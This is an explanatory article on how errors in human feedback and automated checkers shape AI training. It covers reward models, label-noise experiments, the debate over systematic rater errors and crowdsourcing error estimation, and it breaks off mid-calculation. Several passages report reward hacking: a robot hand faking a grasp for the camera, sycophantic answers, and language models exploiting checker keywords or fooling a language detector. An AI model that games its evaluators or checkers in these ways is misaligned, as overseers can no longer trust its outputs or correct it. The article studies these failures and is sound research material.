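# Errors in human feedback when the intended behaviour is poorly understood

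## Human feedback, the behaviour it is meant to teach, and what counts as an error

Developers teach AI models much of their behaviour through human feedback. People label data, score outputs, pick the better of two outputs or approve a finished piece of work, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to fit those judgements. An error in human feedback is a judgement that departs from the intended behaviour, meaning what the people who train the model want it to do, whether or not they can describe it. Some errors are slips, but others come from a poor grasp of the intended behaviour. These are harder to deal with because the evaluator (the person who gives the judgement) has no way of noticing them, and the model still learns from them. They can also enter at many points in training and use. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find human judgement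 at every stage of alignment training, from curating data to overseeing systems at work.

In a well-known case from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were teaching simulated robots and game-playing agents from people's choices between short video clips. One robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to have a grip (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*, 2017). *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such anecdotes, adds that the evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint and that the hand never acquired the fine motor skills that grasping needs. The evaluators knew what grasping is but could not judge depth, so they gave a false approval, meaning that they accepted an output that was wrong.

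### How judgements become a training signal

Labels are the form of feedback that affects a model most directly. In supervised learning, the algorithm gives the model an input, compares its answer with the label a person supplied, and adjusts the model to make that label more probable. It makes this adjustment in the same way whether the label is right or wrong. Demonstrations can work the same way, with the person's action as the label.

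This requires somebody who can produce the right answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but not perform, such as a backflip by a simulated hopping robot. The natural tool for that is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things out and drifts towards whatever earns reward. But reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, over hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can watch that much. So the researchers trained a second model, a reward model, to predict the evaluators' judgements and stand in for them. Three processes ran side by side:

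1. The agent acted, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards higher predicted reward.
2. The system selected pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and an evaluator chose the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them.
3. Supervised learning fitted the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

The third process needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A. The predicted chance that an evaluator prefers A to B is then

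P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Equal sums give a predicted chance of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until these predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. This rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of getting scores from paired comparisons, similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. A reward model can also be trained to predict absolute ratings directly, but Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

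A small amount of human judgement guided a large amount of training, because the reward model scored the behaviour that no person saw. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then took three to five seconds to answer the average query. Training the backflip took about 900 comparisons, which needed less than an hour of an evaluator's time, and about 70 hours of simulated experience.

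Christiano and colleagues allowed for evaluators' mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, regardless of what the clips show. As a result, the predicted chance that a person will choose a given clip never rises above 95%. This accounts for occasional mis-clicks, but it does little for the robot hand, where evaluators made a systematic error because of what the clip showed.

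Suppose evaluators compare a clip of the hand hovering in front of the object with a clip of it fumbling beside the object. They pick the hover, and the reward model learns to score hovering higher. Suppose they then compare a hover with a real grasp. The two look alike on screen, so the evaluators call it a tie or split their votes, and the reward model learns to score both about the same. Reinforcement learning can now reach the same score through either behaviour, and hovering is much easier. This can happen even when every component works as designed. In the published robotics tasks, the reward model received the agent's observations and actions, not the picture on the evaluator's screen. If the same was true for the hand, the reward model may well have had the information to tell a hover from a grasp, but the labels did not train it to use that information.

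Developers have since applied the method to language models, where evaluators compare answers instead of clips. A familiar counterpart of the hover is the sycophantic answer, which tells users what they want to hear rather than what is true or good. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, cites such answers as a sign of how shallow the resulting alignment can be.

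### Intention, judgement and score

In the robot hand example, the intended behaviour is to grasp the object, the judgement is a person's view that one clip looks more like grasping than another, and the score is what the reward model predicts. Human feedback is in error when the judgement does not match the intended behaviour. People often confuse this with a different failure, in which the score does not match the judgement.

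An experiment with the video game Pong shows that a reward model can fail even when every judgement it learns from is correct. Christiano and colleagues replaced the human evaluators with a program that ranked clips by the game's real reward, but gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring any, which produced extremely long, repetitive volleys. The reward model had captured only part of the real reward, because the agent's later play took it into situations that the early clips did not cover. Collecting comparisons throughout training addresses this problem, but it would not have fixed the robot hand's behaviour, since evaluators with the same camera view would have approved the hover again. OpenAI fixed that by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could estimate depth.

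The intended behaviour is also distinct from any written objective. In the driving game Enduro, the game rewards passing other cars, which random exploration seldom achieves. Human evaluators rewarded any progress towards passing, and agents that learned from their choices did better than a comparison agent that learned from the game's reward. The evaluators were doing what the trainers wanted, even though they mislabelled clips by the standard of the game's reward.

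The usual versions of the simulated robotics tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints. Evaluators cannot see torques in a video clip, so the researchers removed the penalty. That was sensible in an experiment about learning from preferences, but it changed the target to fit what evaluators could see. Someone who trains a physical robot and cares about strain on its joints would still need to limit torques that evaluators cannot see.

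### Three standards for calling a judgement wrong

To call a judgement an error, one needs a correct judgement to set beside it, and there is more than one candidate.

The reflection standard compares an evaluator's judgement with the one the same evaluator would give with more time. It suits hurried work, and a lot of feedback is hurried. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) name the limits of human cognition under time pressure as a source of errors that training then builds into AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, treats whether extra time is worthwhile as an open question in its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, because slower evaluators also produce less training data. More time also helps only if evaluators have the evidence they need. The people who judged the robot hand could probably have watched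 the same clip for much longer and still approved it.

Under the expert standard, feedback is correct if it matches what experts agree on. Experimenters like this standard because it gives them an answer key. Shi and colleagues, for instance, compared human and AI raters only on datasets with at least 90% label accuracy and with support from experts or curated answer keys. That is a reasonable bar, but the key could still be wrong on up to one item in ten, and a rater who answers those items correctly would be marked wrong.

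The informed standard asks what the person would want if they knew everything relevant, including how the output eventually turns out. AISI assumes something close to this, that an output has a quality which someone could in theory know, even if nobody can discern it yet. The informed standard comes nearest to what "intended behaviour" means, but it is also the only standard that no experimenter can apply directly. Voudouris and colleagues point out that human values are latent, depend on context, differ between people and cultures, and change over time. Two fully informed people might therefore still want different things. This isn't a concern when judging a grasp or a software bug, but it is for a contested moral question, where the evaluator's "error" may only be a disagreement with somebody else.

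The standards can judge the same rating differently, as an example from nineteenth-century physics shows. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) recall that physicists of the time widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, despite the lack of supporting evidence. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. If a physicist rating essays in 1880 had marked down one that denied the aether, he would very likely have marked it down again after another month of thought, with better arguments, and his colleagues would have agreed. His rating would be an error by the informed standard but not by the reflection or expert standard, and a model trained on his ratings would have learned to affirm the aether.

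Error rates are nearly always measured against the expert standard or an answer key, although people care about the informed standard. This substitution is harmless unless the experts share a mistake, in which case scoring against their consensus counts evaluators who make the same mistake as accurate.

### Hidden facts and unclear criteria

An evaluator can fall short of the informed standard while knowing exactly what to look for. "Does this code contain a subtle bug?" has a definite answer, and programmers would agree on what counts as a bug, but the evaluator can't determine whether there is one. AISI gives the example of judges who have only a program's text and cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. The robot hand and many of the torques are also examples of this problem.

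A reviewer asked whether a research direction is promising may have every relevant document and still not know which considerations matter, or how much. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. At one end is "number-go-up" work, which people evaluate by checking whether a clear metric improved. Normal science is harder to evaluate, though he thinks humanity has a pretty good track record with it. Conceptual research worries him more, because people can evaluate it only by thinking about it, and he considers that a comparatively weak method.

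When a fact is hidden from the evaluator, depth lines, a second camera, a test suite or a specialist can help reveal it. More information does not help in the same way when the criterion is unclear, because the evaluator would not know what the information implied. Voudouris and colleagues include both problems in their list of bottlenecks in human supervision. Limited attention and expertise-limited verification keep facts hidden, while plural and contested values leave the criterion unclear.

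Real tasks mix the two, though often not obviously. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI agent looks for misbehaviour in another model. Someone or something has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret a given run and how to present the findings. None of those decisions has a known correct answer to check against, even though the task looks technical and its results look checkable.

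### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues, following an earlier proposal by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on which answers are right. Fuzzy tasks, such as drawing a conclusion about the implications of a research paper, lack clear criteria, so it is harder to specify whether an output is good, and reasonable experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues also count identifying the objects in an image as fuzzy, because nobody can write down precisely what makes something a bus.

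People cannot state the rule for what counts as a bus, but they judge buses very well, so their labels make a good training signal. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about whether an output is correct is systematically flawed, not merely because the task is fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues apply "hard-to-supervise" only to fuzzy tasks. However, human judgement is flawed in the same way on tasks with a clear criterion whenever the evaluator cannot find out the relevant fact, and the effect on training is the same. This section therefore uses "hard-to-supervise" for the whole right-hand column below.

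| | Evaluators judge reliably | Evaluators' judgement is systematically flawed |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear criterion** | Does the program pass this test? | Is the hand in this single-camera clip holding the object? |
| **Unclear criterion** | Does this image contain a bus? | Is this research direction promising? |

How crisp a task is depends on the evaluator as well as the question. Mathematical proof is a model crisp task, yet Bowkis and colleagues list compelling but false proofs among the mistakes that current AI models make. A tired reader with ten minutes may not be able to check a proof that is checkable in principle.

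Their case that hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks are common rests on argument and the history of science, not on a measured error rate. They acknowledge that this history also offers evidence against their case. Physicists abandoned the aether because experiments kept contradicting it. Feedback data has no such built-in corrective. The 2017 database stored pairs of clips and the evaluator's preference between them, but did not record whether the hand was really holding anything. The first claim to examine is therefore that errors of this kind go unnoticed, because the evaluator cannot see them and the data do not reveal them.

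The second claim is about the learner. The robot hand found a rewarded position by trial and error, and did not need any representation of cameras or people to hover there. A more capable model might instead become an evaluation simulator, which learns to predict what its evaluator will judge correct, mistakes included, and answers accordingly. Its remaining errors would then be exactly those that humans mistakenly approve. Bowkis and colleagues expect optimisation for approval alone to produce a milder form of this, with errors concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Both theoretical arguments and experiments now address whether capable learners go further and model their evaluators' mistakes.

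## Random errors, systematic errors and errors made by the majority

Many evaluator mistakes do no lasting harm to a trained model. How much a mistake matters depends on how often evaluators make it on the same kind of input, and on whether training is based on their most common answer or their average score.

### Three kinds of error

In a task with m possible labels, such as naming the digit in a picture (m = 10), p(k | x) is the probability that an evaluator gives label k to input x, and c is the label that a fully informed person would give it. The error rate on x is 1 − p(c | x).

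- An error is random if nothing about x helps to predict it. Every input then has the same error rate e, and the mistakes spread evenly over the wrong labels, so p(c | x) = 1 − e and each wrong label has probability e / (m − 1).
- An error is systematic if some feature of x does help to predict it, because the error rate or the favoured wrong label changes with that feature. Evaluators who read hastily written 1s as 7s make a systematic error, even if they do so only one time in five.
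- A systematic error is a majority error if some wrong label w is the commonest one for that input: p(w | x) > p(c | x). With more than two labels, w needs only a lead. A wrong label at 40% beats a right one at 35% if the other labels share the rest.

Random errors must be very frequent before a wrong label becomes as likely as the right one. If people choose the wrong label at rate e, and their errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels, the right label remains the most likely of the m labels as long as 1 − e > e / (m − 1), or equivalently e < 1 − 1/m. This holds for error rates below 50% with two labels and below 90% with ten.

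### What a classifier learns from flawed labels

A classifier gives each label a probability q(k | x). Training usually minimises a quantity called cross-entropy, which charges the classifier −log q(k | x) whenever an evaluator's label was k. Averaged over many labels for inputs like x, the charge is

L(q) = −Σ p(k | x) log q(k | x), summed over the labels k

The expected cross-entropy loss is smallest when q, the classifier's distribution over labels, equals p, the evaluators' distribution. Any other q raises the loss by Σ p(k | x) log [p(k | x) / q(k | x)], which is positive whenever the two differ. A flexible enough classifier with enough data therefore learns to reproduce the evaluators' habits, including their errors. If 20% of the labels on pictures of a 1 are 7, the classifier gives 7 a probability of about 20% for those pictures.

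Whether anyone notices the labelling errors depends on how they read the classifier's output. People usually take the label with the highest probability. If 20% of the 1s are mislabelled as 7s, that label is still 1, as it would be with perfect labels. The same holds at 45% if 1 and 7 are the only labels used, but at 55% the most probable label is 7, and the classifier gets every picture of a 1 wrong. A system that instead samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities would call about a fifth of the 1s a 7 at the 20% error rate.

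When the margin is thin, it can take many labels for the majority to be reliably right. If each label independently has a 51% chance of being right and a 49% chance of being a single wrong alternative, the right label leads a little under three-quarters of the time among 1,000 labels and about 98% of the time among 10,000. If the wrong label has the 51% share instead, it leads with those same probabilities, so collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

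### The label-noise experiments of 2017

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how much label noise a neural network can tolerate. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images, added a chosen number of noisily labelled examples for each clean one, and measured accuracy on a separate set with clean labels. In the first experiment, they drew the noisy labels uniformly at random from all the classes. With 100 noisy labels for every clean one, a convolutional network still recognised 91% of the handwritten digits in MNIST. With 10, a larger network correctly classified 85% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. With 5, another network's top five guesses included the true class for 70% of ImageNet images.

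The noisy labels here are random digits, so about one in ten is right by chance. A batch of 101 labels for one digit contains about 11 right labels and 10 of each wrong digit. Nearly nine labels in ten are wrong, but the right label is still the most common.

Rolnick and colleagues explain the result through the adjustments that training makes after each batch of examples. Adjustments from random labels point in different directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. In the limit of very large batches, uniform noise shrinks the useful signal without changing its direction, and when the researchers simulated that limit, accuracy did not fall as noise rose. At ordinary batch sizes, training needs more clean labels as noise rises. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000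 when there were 50. Tolerance for noise also depended on the type of network. A perceptron, the simplest network they tried, reached only 40% accuracy at the noise level where the convolutional network reached 91%.

Their second experiment biased the noise towards one wrong digit. With 20 noisy labels per clean one, they made that digit more common in steps, starting with all wrong digits equally common and ending with that digit as common as the right one. They tried this with wrong digits that a network easily confuses with the right one, with digits it seldom confuses, and with digits in random order. In all three versions, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the wrong digit was almost as common as the right one. The paper's text gives no accuracy figure for the tie, but the alignment researcher John Wentworth later read the published curve as dropping from near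 90% to about 50%, which is what choosing at random between two equally common labels would produce.

The experiments stopped at the point where the correct label tied with a wrong one, so they contain no majority error. They also simplified human error by making the noise depend on the digit and not on the particular picture, so every 1 had the same chance of being labelled a 7. People's mistakes cluster on particular items. If evaluators are right on 95 of every 100 kinds of question and almost always wrong on the other five, their overall error rate is about 5%, far lower than in any of the 2017 experiments. Yet a classifier trained on enough of their labels will get those five kinds wrong every time. If the same 5% of errors were spread evenly over all the questions, the classifier would get none of them wrong.

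### Why ratings are less forgiving

A rating feeds into an average, and an average has no threshold below which errors drop out. Suppose a correct but plain answer earns 7.2 out of 10 on average, a wrong but flattering one earns 7.5, and single ratings scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of 2. If each answer receives n ratings, the difference between the two sample averages has a standard error of

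2 × √(2 / n)

With 10 ratings each, the standard error of the measured gap is 0.89, three times the real gap of 0.3, and the wrong answer ranks first about 63% of the time. With 100 ratings each, the standard error is 0.28 and the wrong answer ranks first about 86% of the time. With 1,000, the standard error is 0.09 and the wrong answer ranks first over 99.9% of the time. The correct answer ranks first only when random error puts it ahead, which happens less often as the number of ratings grows.

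A minority of evaluators can cause this. Suppose four in five evaluators give the flattering but wrong answer 7.0 on average, while one in five is charmed by it and gives it 9.5. Its overall average is 7.5, which is higher than the correct answer's 7.2. Most evaluators score the wrong answer slightly below 7.2, so the correct answer would probably win a majority vote.

The size of the bias needed also differs. A bias changes a classifier's top answer only if it overcomes the right label's lead, which is very large on easy items. Reversing a ranking by average score only requires a bias larger than the difference between the scores two outputs should have received, which can be tiny when both are fairly good.

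Comparisons fall between labels and ratings. When evaluators compare just two answers, the Bradley–Terry rule gives the higher score to the one they choose more often, so a comparison behaves like a label. But a reward model uses comparisons among many outputs to score them all on one scale. If evaluators compare every pair equally often, the rule ranks outputs by their total number of wins, and a flattering answer that reliably beats poor answers can outrank a correct one, even if evaluators usually choose the correct one when comparing the two. A small preference can also have a large effect. In the example above, a single rating of the wrong answer exceeds a single rating of the correct one only about 54% of the time, but a model that always produces the higher-scoring answer will flatter every time.

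*Bias in rationality is much worse than noise* gives a similar example, in which a person values something at $25 but an anchor of $50 pulls the stated value a quarter of the way towards $50, so the observed average converges on $31.25. After a few observations, noise could still explain the discrepancy. With many observations it no longer can, but the data fit an anchored person with simple values and an unbiased person with strange ones equally well.

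### The dispute over predictable errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2022 that human raters make systematic errors, the damaging kind. Item 20 of his *AGI Ruin*, a list published by MIRI of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, calls them "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He reasons that a system that learns to predict human ratings accurately will also learn to predict the errors, and so will give higher scores to the outputs that provoke them. He concludes that a system which perfectly learned and perfectly maximised such ratings would kill the people who gave them. That conclusion depends on a great deal of optimisation pressure (how strongly training or search selects for a high score) as well as flawed ratings.

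The 2017 experiments appear to be evidence against Wentworth's view. He and another alignment researcher, Alex Turner, argued about this in the comments under *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, an imagined dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about alignment. Turner pointed out that networks generalise well even when the noise favours easily confused classes, and that stronger models have improved on the labels of a weaker supervisor in experiments. He concluded that rater error is not obviously lethal, but granted that labelling mistakes will cause some meaningful problems.

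Wentworth answered that the right label was still the most probable one in all the experiments. He read item 20 as being about cases where the label people are most likely to give is not the one they would want on reflection. In those cases, the same results predict that a network will learn the wrong label. He added that he did not think the experiment was very relevant either way.

Turner disagreed with this, arguing that mislabelling a class often, but less than half the time, is also a regular error that can be described compactly. If such errors were the problem, performance should have become noticeably worse as they became more frequent, but over most of the range it did not. Wentworth replied that the curve is flat because accuracy depends only on the network's top answer. The probability the network assigns to the wrong label rises throughout, but accuracy does not fall until the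 wrong label becomes more probable than the right one.

Another commenter objected that accuracy falls somewhat as noise rises, even when the right label is still the most common, whereas the top-answer explanation alone predicts constant accuracy. Someone else suggested that the networks had too little data to ignore the noise. The experiments support this, since the networks needed more clean labels when noise was heavier, and simulating very large batches removed the decline.

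Much of the disagreement concerns the difference between systematic errors and majority errors. Yudkowsky's adjectives describe systematic errors in general, and Turner is right that a classifier can still learn the right label despite a perfectly regular error, as long as the right label remains the most common. Wentworth is right that the experiments stop exactly where majority errors would begin, and the cross-entropy argument leaves little doubt that a well-trained classifier will label a 1 as a 7 if most people do.

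Experiments with artificial noise cannot measure how often people make majority errors on the tasks that matter. Rolnick and colleagues also studied labels and top answers, whereas item 20 is about ratings that a system maximises. The threshold does not protect ratings, so the experiments would be weak evidence against Yudkowsky even if every human error were a minority one. They are no evidence for him either, because label frequencies cannot show that a model which ranks some wrong answers first would kill its operators.

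### Faulty checkers in reinforcement learning

Better evidence about maximised scores comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method an automatic checker, such as a test suite or a program that compares answers, decides whether each output earns a reward. Checkers make two mistakes. A false positive rewards a wrong output, which is the automatic counterpart of an evaluator's false approval, and a false negative rejects a correct one. Let FPR be the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts and FNR the share of correct outputs that it rejects. If the errors are random, an output's expected reward is

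FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × r

where r is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. With both rates at 20%, correct outputs earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The gap is smaller than it should be, but it still favours correct outputs, so training should go more slowly in the same direction. As long as the two rates add up to less than 1, knowing them is enough to undo the distortion on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a correction of this sort, and a second one that needs only the FNR.

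This reasoning fails for systematic errors, because the error rates change as the model learns. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that a model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error but not a random one. It calls a systematic false positive exploitable when the model can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into an otherwise perfect checker in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two language models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on sums of several decimal numbers. With the perfect checker, both models went from solving about 20% of the problems to about 90%. The researchers then made the checker err in one specific way at a time and tracked the reward it gave and the share of answers that were actually correct.

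| Error built into the checker | Effect on real accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flips some verdicts at random | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay, then recovery |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Stalls below the normal level |
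| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts anything that contains "python" | Collapses to near zero |

False negatives did little lasting damage, because the models could learn to avoid whatever the checker rejected. In the most severe case, the ban on English, the checker at first rejected almost every correct answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words, which made the language detector misclassify its text. Both then improved at arithmetic. However, Egashira and colleagues note that if a checker rejects every answer in some domain, the model has no accepted alternative to learn and gets no useful signal there.

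In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem (four in these experiments), and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the checker accepted near misses, it was approving almost every output by about step 50. These false positives stalled training because when all four attempts were rewarded, none scored above the average and the model had nothing to learn from.

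The two keywords had such different effects because of what the models wrote alongside them. Models trained with the "Certainly" trigger mostly put the word in front of otherwise sound working. Those trained with "python" wrote Python-like code that was never run, then gave an arbitrary number as the answer. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with "conditional advantage", which is how far outputs containing the trigger score, on average, above or below their group by the true standard of correctness. For triggers that were common from the start, a positive value tended to go with a plateau and a negative value with collapse. Rare triggers with a negative value usually faded away, since correct answers seldom contained them.

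An overall error rate captures none of this. In one comparison, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, so that it accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. This lowered the initial false positive rate, but the results got worse, particularly for OLMo, probably because the one-sided reward biased the model's answers in that direction. Occasional use of a perfect checker helped with some errors more than others. Using it on one step in ten mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step.

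The experiment used small models on a single arithmetic task, with errors that the researchers designed and inserted one at a time. Real checkers may have several faults that interact. Human evaluators don't simply filter for keywords, but one who gives better marks to a confident tone makes an error similar to the "Certainly" rule. The asymmetry between the two kinds of mistake should also apply to human evaluators wherever a model can find what gets a wrong answer approved, but this is an inference that the experiment did not test.

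Two later papers study errors that occur in checkers without anyone planting them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) maps the false positives of a deployed test suite for code, task by task and before training, and then compares them with what training rewards. It also recounts earlier work on generating programs until one passes the tests, where false positives limit how well the method can do, however much computing it uses. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites an answer known to be correct. If the rewrite preserves the meaning, any rejection is a false negative, and if it changes the meaning, any acceptance is a false positive. Nobody has to judge the individual cases, but the method needs an answer already known to be correct, and on a hard-to-supervise task the evaluators cannot reliably supply one.

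## Why shared errors cannot be found by comparing evaluators

People can discover a labelling mistake in four ways: someone already knows the right answer, another evaluator disagrees, the same evaluator looks again and changes the label, or a later event shows that the label was wrong. Each depends on a condition that hard-to-supervise tasks tend not to meet.

People who run labelling projects often mix in items with known answers and count how many each evaluator gets right. This works only if those answers came from a more reliable method than the evaluators have, such as a measurement or a longer investigation. If nobody understands the intended behaviour, the answer key can contain the same mistakes the evaluators make.

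Having an evaluator judge the same items twice helps catch errors caused by haste. An evaluator who errs at random on 10% of two-way choices will make the same mistake on both passes only 1% of the time. An evaluator who misunderstands the question has no reason to change the answer on the second pass. Comparing one person's two passes is like comparing two evaluators who share every misconception.

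Later consequences can reveal a labelling mistake only if some event, such as a program crashing or a patient recovering, depends on whether the label was right. Someone must also observe the event, and it must happen before the mistake has done serious harm.

Finding errors through disagreement requires only that two people label the same items and make different mistakes. Statisticians have developed methods that use these disagreements to flag suspicious items and to estimate each evaluator's accuracy without any known answers.

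### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were concerned with patient records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true response may not be available. In their model, every item has a true label that nobody sees. Each labeller has a table of error rates, now called a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each answer for each true label. Finally, the labellers' answers are independent given the truth:

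P(answers j₁, …, j_M | truth k) = P₁(j₁ | k) × … × P_M(j_M | k)

According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the model's key assumption is that once the true label is known, one labeller's mistake gives no information about whether another labeller made one too. The labellers' answers can still be related, because good labellers tend to give the true label and so often agree.

Error rates would be easy to count if the true labels were known, and the true labels would be easy to infer if the error rates were known. Dawid and Skene's algorithm alternates between the two:

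1. Guess the true labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count each labeller's errors.
3. Use those error rates to work out how probable each true label is, then return to step 2 until the numbers settle.

Dawid and Skene called the procedure slow but sure. In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) cautioned that although every round improves the fit, the process can settle on a solution that is only locally the best, depending on the initial guess.

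The result can be much better than a majority vote. If the two labels are equally common, a labeller who is right with probability p on both kinds of item gets a vote of weight log(p / (1 − p)). The weight is 2.20 for a labeller who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one labeller of the first kind can outvote five of the second. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) says that the model simplifies reality but calls it a workhorse of crowdsourcing.

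For two labels and three labellers, no repeated guessing is necessary. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, give a formula that needs only the rate at which each pair agrees. Code the true label Y and each labeller's answer v as +1 or −1. The product vY is then +1 when the labeller is right and −1 when the labeller is wrong, so its average is

a = E[vY] = P(right) − P(wrong) = 2 × P(right) − 1

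A labeller who is right 90% of the time has a = 0.8, and one who guesses has a = 0. Nobody can compute this average directly, because nobody sees Y. But the average product of two labellers' answers is observable, and since Y² is always 1,

E[v₁v₂] = E[v₁Y × v₂Y] = E[v₁Y] × E[v₂Y] = a₁a₂

The middle step requires independent mistakes given the truth. In this simple version, each labeller must also be equally accurate on positive and negative items. Three labellers make three pairs, which give three equations in three unknowns:

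|a₁| = √( E[v₁v₂] × E[v₁v₃] / E[v₂v₃] )

Suppose the average products are 0.48 for labellers 1 and 2, 0.32 for 1 and 3, and 0.24 for 2 and 3. Then |a₁| = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.6 and 0.4 for labellers 2 and 3, so the three labellers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

The formula gives only the size of a, not its sign, because reversing the sign of all three labellers' values leaves every product unchanged. Three labellers who are right 90% of the time agree with each other as often as three who are wrong 90% of the time. Fu and colleagues resolve this by assuming that labellers are, on average, better than random. That is reasonable for most tasks, but the labels alone cannot support it.

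### A misconception that leaves no trace

Suppose three labellers are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, on a task where half the items are positive. Each has a = 0.8, so the average product for every pair is 0.64, and the formula correctly returns 90%.

Now suppose that all three hold the same misconception, which affects a fifth of the positive items and a fifth of the negative ones. On those items each labeller gives the wrong answer 90% of the time, with independent slips as before. On the remaining items they are still right 90% of the time. Their true accuracy is

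0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

The average product for a pair is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on ordinary items and (−0.8) × (−0.8) = 0.64 on the affected items, so the formula gives 90% again.

| | No misconception | Shared misconception on a fifth of items |
|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise product | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Items on which all three agree | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy that the formula reports | 90% | 90% |
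| Each labeller's true accuracy | 90% | 74% |
| Majority vote is right | 97% | 78% |
| Unanimous answer is right | 99.9% | 80% |

A more elaborate analysis of the same labels would do no better, because each of the eight possible combinations of answers is exactly as common in one case as in the other. Let T be the answer that the labellers' shared understanding implies, which matches the truth on ordinary items and contradicts it on the affected ones. T is +1 or −1, just as Y is, and each labeller independently follows it 90% of the time, so every step of the derivation holds with T in place of Y. The method therefore correctly measures how often each labeller follows the shared understanding, but presents that number as the labeller's accuracy.

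As with any majority error, collecting more labels doesn't help. The estimate settles more firmly on 90%, and the majority vote approaches T.

The labels also don't limit how much of the task the misconception covers. If it affects a share f of both kinds of item, true accuracy is 90% − 80% × f, but the distribution of labels is the same for every f from 0 to 1. Assuming that labellers are better than random rules out values of f above one half, but the data don't narrow the range further. Some training methods assume a bound on unknown errors, and their users have to get that bound from a source other than the labels.

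An analyst who knew the true accuracy of these labellers would notice that they agree too often for their errors to be independent. Independent labellers who are right 74% of the time agree on about 62% of items, but these agree on 82%. Without knowing the true accuracy, the analyst would take the high agreement as a sign that the labellers are accurate. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) states this rule for algorithms that classify particle collisions. If two classifiers make independent errors, a high correlation between them is strong evidence that both are accurate.

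The example depends on the misconception affecting positive and negative items equally. If it made labellers mislabel 40% of the positive items and none of the negative ones, it would still affect a fifth of the total, but T would be positive for only 30% of items. Someone who knew from another source that half the items were positive would see that something was wrong. Fu and colleagues let the user supply this proportion or estimate it from the votes, but an estimate from the votes would hide the problem again.

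Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, only one set of error rates fits data from the Dawid–Skene model. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), these proofs came well after the original algorithm and began with special cases. They don't conflict with the example, because they assume that evaluators' labels are independent given the truth. The shared misconception violates that assumption, and the violation cannot be detected from the labels.

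### Evaluators with different blind spots

An obvious remedy is to add somebody who doesn't share the misconception. Suppose a fourth labeller joins the three above and is right 90% of the time on every kind of item. The average product of the newcomer's answers with those of any original labeller is 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.384, because the originals' true a is only 0.48. Applying the formula to the newcomer and two of the originals gives the newcomer

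√(0.384 × 0.384 / 0.64) = 0.48

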